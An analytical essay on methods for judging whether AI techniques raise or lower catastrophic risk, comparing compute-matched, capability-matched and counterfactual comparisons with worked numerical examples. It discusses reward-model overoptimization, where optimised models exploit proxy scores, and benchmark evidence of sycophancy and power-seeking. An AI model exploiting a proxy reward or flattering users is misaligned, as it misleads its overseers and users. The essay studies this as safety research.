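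If it holds, small experiments can seriously understate both capability and risk at the frontier. The choice of older method matters too. The paper considers a series of transformers that grow each year and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

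*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant multiplier is the wrong model, but suggests another reason for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Developers with fixed budgets might have looked for different methods, so a comparison that fixes the budget and assumes that everything else would have gone on as it did may not hold. The paper illustrates dependence on scale with an extreme case, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until T grows.

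### Where the comparison misleads

As the worked calculation showed, the comparison ignores any capability a substitute would have supplied. This is usually a mistake when estimating the effect on the world, but not when judging one developer's two options.

A second problem is that a compute-matched comparison fixes the budget, which assumes that the developer takes the whole gain as capability. If the developer used the whole tenfold gain to cut spending instead, risk would be 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%, and the technique would look beneficial. If investors doubled the budget because of the better return, effective compute would rise twentyfold and risk would reach about 3.4%. Budgets and efficiency have grown together for a decade, which suggests that spending is more likely to rise than fall.

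Making a capability cheaper also changes who can have it. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of efficiency, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described for training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the leaders move ahead. Comparing one developer's results at equal compute captures only the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest investors and then spread. They think this delay matters a great deal because it gives the leaders and governments time to prepare defences. A technique could shorten the delay without changing any single developer's result at equal compute.

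It is still unclear how strong the access effect is. If the most valuable improvements work best at large scale, small developers gain less from them than the leaders do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that leading companies may keep improvements secret or tie them to their own hardware and data, which would slow others' progress, though it still predicts that small developers will catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. However, Pilz and colleagues mention that where performance has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, leaders soon have nothing more to gain and everyone else catches up.

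A third bias favours techniques that make systems weaker. Suppose a technique wastes nine tenths of the compute and makes the system 50% riskier at any given level of capability. Effective compute falls tenfold, which halves the risk from 2% to 1%, and the safety multiplier of 1.5 brings it back up to 1.5%. That is still below 2%, so the technique passes as a safety improvement, as it would with any multiplier below 2. The developer could have done better by skipping the technique and training a smaller model with a tenth of the compute, which would have had a risk of 1%. Someone who thinks AI systems should be weaker may welcome the result anyway, but a developer that wants a certain level of capability will buy more compute to reach it, and the system will then be 50% riskier than one built without the technique.

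### Why run it anyway

Despite these faults, a compute-matched comparison is the easiest of the three to run as a proper experiment, because the researcher controls both systems and can fix the budget in advance. The researcher does not have to find a control that exactly matches the new system's score, decide which benchmark to match on, or guess what rival laboratories would have done. Davidson and colleagues would have preferred to replace their own design with one that trains a single family of models as efficiently as possible, with and without the technique, and compares them on benchmarks chosen beforehand. A safety study could use the same design and add tests of harmful behaviour.

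Few studies have come close to comparing safety at equal compute. An old one tested WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a browser, on truthfulness, which is at least related to safety. Its developers also had it choose the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, these changes helped a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it to 175 billion parameters, which takes about 220 times as much training compute. The models with and without browsing used nearly the same training compute because the extra training was tiny, but they differed in inference compute because producing several answers takes more compute than producing one. Outperforming a 220-fold increase in training compute also doesn't show that browsing made the model very truthful, since size may have done little for truthfulness.

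The more recent *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that GPT-oss-120b gave more safe responses with more reasoning effort. More effort also means more inference compute, so the improvement could come from reasoning or from extra computation of any kind. To separate the two, a comparison would need to give the low-effort setting the same number of operations to use in another way. The model could write many short answers and take a majority vote on whether to refuse, or a second model could read the long text first and look for a harmful purpose. If that closed most of the gap, little of the improvement would be due to reasoning.

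That control would match only inference compute. A full compute-matched test would also need a second version of GPT-oss-120b, trained by putting the compute used for reasoning training into more initial training or more safety training instead. Outside researchers who have only the finished model can't make that version.

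## Comparison at equal capability

A capability-matched comparison estimates which way of reaching a given capability is safer, assuming that systems with that capability will exist anyway. In the worked calculation, the technique reduced risk by 30% on this comparison, from 4.0% to 2.8%. This figure excludes the doubling of risk that came with the extra capability.

### The direct effect of a technique

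Causal inference has standard terms for what a comparison at equal capability leaves out. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. The pill's total effect is the whole difference it makes to the risk of clots. Its direct effect is the difference that remains when we hold pregnancy fixed, and its indirect effect is the part that comes from reducing pregnancies. The pill could raise the risk directly and still lower it overall.

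Capability plays the part of pregnancy here, with the signs reversed. The fictional technique lowers risk directly, through its safety multiplier, and raises it indirectly by making systems more capable. Holding capability fixed removes the indirect effect and leaves the direct one. Pearl usually measures effects as differences but also allows ratios, which suit our model because its two effects multiply. The total effect is 2.8 ÷ 2.0, or 1.4, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

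ln 1.4 = ln 0.7 + ln 2

0.336 = −0.357 + 0.693

The compute-matched comparison gives the total on the left. The capability-matched comparison gives only ln 0.7.

In percentage points, the direct effect depends on the level at which we hold capability. At the old level, the technique lowers risk from 2.0% to 1.4%, a fall of 0.6 points. At the new level, it lowers risk from 4.0% to 2.8%, a fall of 1.2 points. The indirect effect, from the extra capability, is an increase of 1.4 points if the safety benefit is already in place and 2.0 points if it isn't. Either way, the total effect is +0.8 points (−0.6 + 1.4 or −1.2 + 2.0). *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) uses the convention behind the first sum, measuring the direct effect with the intermediate variable (here, capability) held where it would have been without the treatment. Our worked calculation matched systems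 at the new level, so its direct effect is twice as large in points as it would be under that convention.

The choice of capability level matters even more if the safety multiplier changes with capability. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the patient's usual level of zero, the drug appears useless, but at a higher dose of aspirin it works. The safety benefit of reading a model's chain of thought might depend on capability in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues' argument applies to tasks hard enough that the model has to write out some of its reasoning. A comparison between systems too weak to attempt such tasks could miss the benefit.

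Statisticians usually warn against holding fixed anything that the treatment itself changes. The classic reference is Rosenbaum (1984), *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*. For example, *Protocol For An Observational Study On The Effects Of Combinations Of Adverse Childhood Experiences On Adult Depression* (2025) criticises earlier work for adjusting for education, marital status and employment. A bad childhood can affect all three, so the adjustment may remove part or all of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, calls this kind of adjustment "almost always a bad idea".

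The warning applies mainly to estimates of the total effect. Someone estimating the direct effect removes the indirect effect on purpose, which is a mistake only if they present the result as the technique's whole effect on risk.

The direct effect is useful because it can carry over to settings where the total effect may not. Pearl points out that the pill's direct effect is a stable biological relationship that doesn't depend on marital status or anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant, so it holds from one society to another. A safety multiplier might also hold across laboratories with different budgets and rivals. But it might not, since experiments on safety training have found that the sign of an effect can depend on the environment in which researchers measure it.

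### Equal on which measure?

Two systems with the same average score can differ in the skills that matter most for risk. Suppose the fictional technique and its control match on a broad set of benchmarks, but the technique has an advantage in biology equivalent to a further threefold increase in effective compute. If the risk we care about depends on biology, that advantage multiplies risk by about 1.39. The comparison then gives a safety multiplier of 0.7 × 1.39, or about 0.97, so most of the apparent benefit disappears. Matching on biology instead would give 0.7.

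Systems with equal scores can also differ in reliability. One system might always solve the same 80% of tasks, while another solves any given task on 80% of attempts. Both score 80%, but a user who can check the answers and try three times will get a correct answer from the second system on about 99% of tasks. On a job of ten steps with no retries, the second system succeeds only about 11% of the time, while the first succeeds whenever it can do all ten steps. Which system is more dangerous depends on whether a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker.

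People also hold different things fixed when they argue about real techniques. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended language model agents by holding capability fixed, and reinforcement learning from human feedback by holding usefulness fixed. A system can be as capable as another but less useful, for example if it refuses too many requests.

An older experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model's answers for a high predicted score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared two ways of optimising the answers. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning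 trains the model to produce high-scoring answers.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell because heavy optimisation favoured answers that exploited the proxy's mistakes.

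They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score followed

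best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that differ between the methods. At equal divergence, reinforcement learning was slower to improve the gold score and slower to spoil it. Best-of-n therefore looks better after a little optimisation, but it also starts to do harm at a smaller divergence.

At equal proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first achieved a lower gold score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

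*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results, finding that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model that once the divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, the amount of preference data limits how much better the answers can get. Two systems at equal divergence may therefore be at very different stages if their reward models learned from different amounts of data. In their experiments, the best achievable gold score grew with data in much the same way under best-of-n and under an idealised form of reinforcement learning. They calculated the latter by reweighting sampled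 answers, without training any language model by reinforcement learning, so this result does not contradict the difference that Gao and colleagues found in practice.

Matching on the proxy score also has a weakness, because both methods learn to exploit that score. A developer comparing real systems has benchmarks but no gold score. If a technique includes training aimed at a benchmark, matching on that benchmark pairs the new system with a control that is generally more capable. The new system may then look safer partly because it is less capable than its score suggests. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching on tests that neither developer could have trained for.

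### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The safety score also needs checking, because some safety tests, like MT-Bench, mostly measure capability. Any gain that comes from capability alone disappears when we compare models of equal capability. Ren and colleagues investigated how common it is for safety tests to mostly measure capability.

Their study covered 27 base models and 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a large Mixtral model. They ranked the models by the capability score described earlier, which accounted for 78.3% of the variation in benchmark results among base models. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if they are reversed. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For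 comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, also used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
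| Human preference between chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Even-handed decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge but often did not behave better, and they were more sycophantic. A technique that raises capability could therefore make sycophancy worse when models are matched on compute but leave it unchanged when they are matched on capability. The weapons result almost follows from the design of the test, since a model with less knowledge gets a safer score.

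The study's clearest example is calibration, which means expressing the right amount of confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, adds the error in a model's stated confidence to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores 0.10. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of the confidence error alone. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

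The version of the study presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, shows how much these figures depend on the researchers' choices. In it, Ren and colleagues used 24 base models and 22 chat models, and moved GPQA from the safety benchmarks to the benchmarks that define capability. The two versions also disagree about MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tests whether a model seeks power and acts unethically. The correlations are between −46% and −53% in one version and between 46% and 55% in the other. Because the sizes are so similar, one version probably scored the games in the wrong direction, but people who read only one version would reach opposite conclusions about whether capable models seek more power, depending on which they read.

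The correlation between safety scores and capability also depends on the kind of model. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, it was −25% among base models and 55% among chat models. Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should create more positive correlations like the one among chat models, so that models become safer as they become more capable.

Both versions predate the first reasoning models, and their benchmarks mostly test question answering. The 2025 and 2026 agent tests described with the worked calculation also gave mixed results, though none repeats the original analysis on current models.

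### From correlation to a matched experiment

A correlation between capability and safety scores across existing models describes a benchmark and can't show what a particular technique does. A safety score may track capability closely and still improve, at fixed capability, when a developer adopts a better method. The models also differ in their developers, training data and safety budgets, and more than one of these differences may have contributed to the correlation.

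Pairing existing models that have equal scores doesn't solve this and can introduce a new bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this bias with the example of a life-saving treatment. The treatment may keep alive some weak patients who would otherwise have died, so the treated survivors are frailer on average than the untreated ones. Comparing survivors therefore makes the treatment look worse than it is. Similarly, a model that needed a technique to reach a certain score probably had fewer other advantages than a model that reached it without the technique.

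Suppose a careful developer has ten times the effective compute of a careless one, and its good practices cut risk by 40% at any level of capability. The careless developer adopts the fictional technique and reaches the same capability. Its system has a risk of 0.7 × 4%, or 2.8%, while the careful developer's system, built without the technique, has a risk of 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4%. The technique appears to raise risk by about a sixth, although it actually lowers it by 30%. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression Coefficients* (2025) distinguishes this kind of unintended bias from the removal of the indirect effect, which is the purpose of a capability-matched comparison. Ignoring capability would not give the right answer either. Rosenbaum concluded that in observational studies, estimates can be biased whether or not one adjusts for a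 variable the treatment has changed.

A proper experiment would train one family of models at several sizes on the same data, apply the technique to a copy of each, and measure capability and harmful behaviour in all of them. Plotting harm against capability gives one curve with the technique and one without, and the gap between the curves at a given capability level is the technique's direct effect at that level. AI researchers can make this comparison more easily than medical researchers because they can copy a model exactly and train it with and without the technique. Pearl notes that measuring the natural direct effect in people would require testing the same patients with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible.

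Researchers can change capability only indirectly, through model size, data, further training or longer thinking, and each of these may affect risk differently. A control that reaches the target score with a larger model may give a different safety multiplier from one that reaches it by thinking for longer. OpenAI's comparison of a small model reasoning at length with a larger one reasoning briefly comes close to the right design for monitorability, but its result applies to that pair of methods. Studies should therefore report how the control reached the target score as well as the score itself.

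### What matching leaves out

Even a perfect experiment at equal capability would leave out the harm a technique does by raising capability. Suppose a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 100 and a safety multiplier of 0.95. On the fictional curve, it raises yearly risk from 2% to 7.6%. A control of equal capability has a risk of 8%, so the comparison counts the technique as a safety improvement. It would do the same for any technique with a multiplier below 1, however large its compute-equivalent gain.

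Measured in percentage points, the comparison favors more powerful techniques. A technique with the same multiplier of 0.95 and no capability gain lowers risk from 2% to 1.9%, an improvement of 0.1 points. The powerful technique shows an improvement of 0.4 points because the comparison applies the same 5% reduction to a much more dangerous control. Ratios avoid this distortion, since both techniques then show a 5% reduction, but they still don't show the powerful technique's large rise in risk from 2%.

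The control may also be a system that nobody would have built. Matching the powerful technique's capability without using it takes a hundred times today's effective compute. If developers could have reached only ten times today's level, and had no other improvement available, the riskiest system they could have built without the technique would have had a 4% risk. The 7.6% system looks safe only when compared with a hypothetical 8% system. For abilities that depend on tools, such as browsing the web, no control is possible, even a hypothetical one.

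Even if developers would eventually have reached the same capability without the technique, a comparison at equal capability ignores how much sooner the technique gets them there, and so ignores any harm from having less time to prepare.

### When developers aim for a set capability

Someone who favours the capability-matched comparison can reply that developers choose a level of capability first and then spend whatever it takes to reach it. On this view, a better technique saves them money but doesn't change what they build. This might fit an insurance company that wants a model to handle routine claims. Once the model does the job well enough, further capability is worth little to the company, and it would rather keep the savings. It could also fit a developer if a regulation, or a safety policy it actually follows, kept it from going past a certain level.

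The reply then works, but only if the comparison is made at the capability level the developer was aiming for. If the insurer would have been content with today's capability, the technique lowers its risk from 2.0% to 1.4%. The larger reduction, from 4.0% to 2.8%, applies only to a developer who would otherwise have paid for ten times as much training compute.

Most developers probably take part of the gain as lower cost and part as higher capability. According to the worked calculation, the fictional technique reduces risk as long as the developer raises effective compute by less than a factor of about 3.3.

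The reply looks weak for the leading laboratories. Their spending has grown along with the efficiency of their methods, which is hard to explain if they were aiming for a fixed capability and keeping the savings. They may well have targets, but a target such as beating a rival's latest model rises when the rival adopts the technique too. If two laboratories with fixed budgets both adopt it and each tries to stay ahead of the other, they take the whole gain as capability rather than savings, and the compute-matched comparison describes the result better.

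## Comparison with what developers would have done instead

Comparisons at equal compute and at equal capability both fix in advance what the developer without the technique has. A trajectory-matched comparison has to estimate it. It is the difference between two expected courses of AI development, one in which a developer introduces the technique and one in which that developer doesn't. Nobody knows exactly what would happen in either case, so each side covers many possible courses, and we weight the risk of each by its probability:

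safety impact = Σ P(course | with) × risk(course) − Σ P(course | without) × risk(course)

where Σ means adding up over all the courses considered.

The world "without" a technique can mean two things. If we are judging one developer's decision to release it, we compare against a world where that developer holds it back and someone else may release it later. If we want to know whether the world is better off because the technique exists at all, we compare against a world where nobody ever finds it. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same technique. The definition above uses the first meaning, which fits most real decisions.

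### What the estimate requires

We first need to estimate the chance that others would have found the technique. Others would almost certainly have found a trick that anyone can test by typing into a chatbot. But if a method's benefit appears only in a very large training run, perhaps three or four laboratories could have found it.

The length of the delay matters just as much. Once a rival has introduced the technique, the two courses of action differ little, so most of the difference in risk comes from the months before that.

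Developers would have used a substitute in those months, so we also need to know the substitute's capability gain and safety multiplier. The dispute over whether supervised training could have replaced human-feedback training is partly about these two quantities.

The replacement share and the delay are also related. If a substitute works well, rivals have less reason to look for the original technique, so a high replacement share can go with a long delay. Someone who estimates the two separately will probably miss this.

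### A worked example over one year

In the earlier fictional example, yearly risk is 2.0% with existing methods and 2.8% with the technique. Suppose one of three things happens if the technique's developer holds back.

There is a 60% chance that a rival introduces the same technique four months later. Risk then runs at 2.0% for four months and 2.8% for eight, which averages about 2.53%. There is a 30% chance that developers adopt a substitute straight away, with 80% of the capability gain and no safety benefit, which gives 3.48%. And there is a 10% chance that nothing changes during the year, which leaves risk at 2.0%. The expected risk without the technique is

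0.6 × 2.53% + 0.3 × 3.48% + 0.1 × 2.0% ≈ 2.76%

The technique therefore raises risk by about 0.04 percentage points and looks very slightly harmful. If ten points of probability move from the rival to the substitute, making the chances 50%, 40% and 10%, the expected risk without the technique rises to about 2.86%, and the technique looks slightly beneficial. Moving just four points is enough to reverse the verdict, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a 60% chance from a 56% chance here.

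The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Risk without the technique | Effect of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76% | +0.04 points |
| Ten points of probability move from the rival to the substitute | 2.86% | −0.06 points |
| The rival takes three months | 2.80% | about zero |
| The rival takes eight months | 2.60% | +0.20 points |
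| Developers use the substitute while waiting for the rival | 3.06% | −0.26 points |
| The substitute is ready only halfway through the year | 2.54% | +0.26 points |
| The substitute is as safe as the technique | 2.45% | +0.35 points |

What developers do while they wait matters more than a few months' difference in the delay. A longer wait means less risk if they carry on with existing methods, so the technique looks worse for having ended the wait. But if they turn to the riskier substitute, a longer wait means more risk and the technique looks better. An estimate of the delay is therefore of little use without an estimate of what developers would have done during it.

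The verdict also depends on what "without the technique" means. If nobody ever finds the technique and the other two outcomes keep their relative odds of three to one, the expected risk is about 3.11%, and the technique lowers it by about 0.31 percentage points. So under the original assumptions, the technique's existence leaves the world better off, but the developer that introduced it made things very slightly worse by not leaving it to a rival.

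The example covers only a year, so it leaves out any later slowdown that faster progress now might cause.

### How soon others found step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting is one of the better-documented cases of repeated discovery in AI. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, traces it to July 2020, about two months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Early users, some of whom accessed the model through the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2, noticed that it failed at most simple multiplication. They found they could get the right answer by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. EleutherAI, an open research group, later discovered the same technique, as did several academic groups, which gave it names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

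The forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* suggests how little the discovery required. The writer used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, first asking it to split the task into steps. Two separate copies of the model then did the work, one taking the first number from the list and the other keeping a running total. The writer called the idea unoriginal and thought anyone patient could reproduce the result in an hour, though GPT-3 made mistakes with larger sums and finding the right prompts took some persistence.

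We can't be sure how independent these discoveries were. Gwern puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks and mentions that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely in 2020, so some of the later groups may have heard about it. Even so, removing any one of these people probably wouldn't have delayed the discovery by more than a few months.

Use of the technique spread much more slowly. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made chain-of-thought prompting well known came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. During that time, a model OpenAI had already released was much more capable than most people realised. A trajectory-matched comparison depends on when enough developers use a technique to change the risk, which may be long after the technique first appears on a forum.

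The evidence also doesn't apply to trained reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, more than four years after players of a text adventure had found the prompting trick, and we can't tell from the history of prompting why training came so much later. Earlier models may have been too weak for the training to work, in which case others would have succeeded at about the same time as OpenAI. Or the training might have worked in 2022 if someone had tried hard enough, in which case the date depended much more on who happened to try.

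### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have better data on how long other developers take to match a leading model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama-3-405B. But DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open-weight reasoning model, arrived only four months after o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up. The difference makes sense if GPT-4's lead came mostly from scale, which takes time and money to match, while the first reasoning models needed little extra training compute.

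More recent figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, and according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

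A lag in points doesn't convert neatly into months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page shows open-weight models about seven months behind on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Epoch AI's index shows a gap of roughly three to seven months since R1. The newsletter also calls the index incomplete, because its coding tests run every model in the same basic set-up, while developers now train their models to work inside more elaborate software such as Claude Code.

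*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. That estimate could be too high, because people who run private tests often use open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

There are good reasons not to use either estimate of the lag, four months or eight, as the rival's delay in the worked example. Using eight months instead of four would change the technique's added risk from 0.04 points to 0.20.

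### Why copying is different from discovering

A developer that copies a technique already knows it works. OpenAI did not publish the full method for o1, but anyone who saw its charts knew that training a model to reason was worth a large investment, and could stop spending on ideas that had looked just as promising a month earlier. DeepSeek still had to work out much of the method for R1. It released R1 four months after o1, but we can't infer from that how long it would have taken if OpenAI had not shown its results.

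A follower can also copy the leader by distilling its model, which would not exist in a world without the technique. The lags above measure overall capability, including differences in chips, data and staff, so a four-month lag in overall score doesn't mean that any particular technique arrives four months late.

Independent discovery usually takes a given developer longer than copying, but the trajectory depends on the first rival to find the technique, and there may be many rivals. Suppose six laboratories are working on similar problems, and each would need two years on average to find the technique alone, with the same chance of success every month. Each has about a 39% chance of finding it within a year. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is about 95%, and the expected wait for the first success is four months.

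The laboratories are not really independent, because they read the same papers, hire from one another and buy the same chips. If all six are missing the same insight, having six of them hardly helps, and the chance falls back towards 39%. But if the last thing they needed has just become available to everyone, all of them may be weeks away.

Open-weight developers are also probably the wrong group to use for this comparison. The laboratory most likely to have discovered trained reasoning next was one of OpenAI's closed rivals, which had similar numbers of chips and similar starting models. It might have made the discovery before R1 appeared. We can't find out when it would have done so, because after September 2024 no laboratory could discover independently that training models to reason works.

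A better source of evidence would be techniques that laboratories kept secret. If one laboratory uses a method privately for a year and others then publish it without having heard of it, the interval measures how long independent discovery took. Laboratories have internal records that would establish these dates, and they could disclose old ones with little commercial harm. Leaks and staff moving between companies would still shorten some intervals.

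### The case that technical progress is largely fixed

Because there is so little direct evidence about AI, people on both sides of the argument cite the history of technology. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. A 2025 essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025) adds that Merton considered the idea of multiple discovery to be a multiple discovery itself, because people had described it repeatedly since at least the early nineteenth century.

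Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) draw a general claim from this history in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that our choices now will hardly change which technologies humanity develops, in what order, or how. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and so has an interest in this conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, until someone had learned to grind lenses. Once the last prerequisite is in place, several people tend to take the next step at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers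 for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both developed irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracy despite having been separate for more than 10,000 years. They conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.

They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They cite this as an example of invention following quickly once the conditions are right. Two years is quick historically, but in the worked example, a rival that took two years would change nothing within the year. The technique would then raise risk by the full 0.8 points, just as in a compute-matched comparison.

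Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's claim with citation data instead of collected anecdotes. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper in place of the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high D means the paper has largely replaced its sources. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper mostly replaces its most-cited source, and that if several papers replace the same source, they are probably alternative solutions to the same problem.

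Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers from more than 40 million journal articles and looked for groups that shared a most-cited reference. Breakthroughs tended to come in groups, but the group sizes were very uneven, which doesn't fit Merton's model of discoveries arriving at random at a steady average rate. They found the same unevenness in three other collections, including one of protein structures. An average rate of multiple discovery is therefore a poor guide for judging a particular AI technique, since a few problems have many simultaneous discoverers and others have far fewer.

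The method probably overstates how replaceable a discovery is, because two papers can displace the same source without containing the same idea. In one of the study's examples, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results, Turing with an imaginary machine and Church with a system of symbolic functions. The study also counts Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA and Franklin and Gosling's as independent, although Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory.

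The study's conclusion is also weaker than its title suggests. Li and colleagues think that funding and institutions don't determine whether breakthroughs happen but do influence how and when, and a trajectory-matched comparison depends almost entirely on those two things.

### The case for contingency

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out inventions that had only one inventor, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that somebody else would have found a given one. Clancy reviews attempts to estimate this rate in *How common is independent discovery?* and concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for the rest. Trained reasoning may well have belonged to the first group by 2024. A small change to a training recipe that turns out to make models easier to oversee might belong to the second, because fewer people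 would have been looking for it.

The most direct reply to Mechanize is *Technocalvinism* by Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which disputes the historical cases. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never had them pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Even if such gaps eventually close, a claim that allows for delays of a thousand years is very hard to prove wrong, and Drago calls it unfalsifiable.

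Drago's more recent examples are closer to the question about AI. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Google published the transformer design when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there didn't expect it to succeed, and the investment boom followed.

These examples show that a few people's decisions can speed up or delay AI developments, but not by how much. Drago's claim that such choices brought general AI decades closer goes well beyond this evidence. He supports it by noting that experts now expect general AI much sooner than they did in 2020, but we can't infer from that change what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Somebody else might have released a popular chatbot within the year.

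The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict a technology when good substitutes exist. They say this explains the restrictions on nuclear power, since people could burn coal or gas instead. They also accept that delay is possible. But they firmly claim that nobody will give up a technology that has a large advantage and no substitute, such as nuclear weapons or, in their view, full automation. A single capability technique is more like nuclear power, because developers can usually get much of the gain in other ways. So by Barnett and colleagues' own argument, developers have some choice of method.

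The nuclear example also shows why the substitute's safety matters. Many countries that restricted nuclear power burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people.

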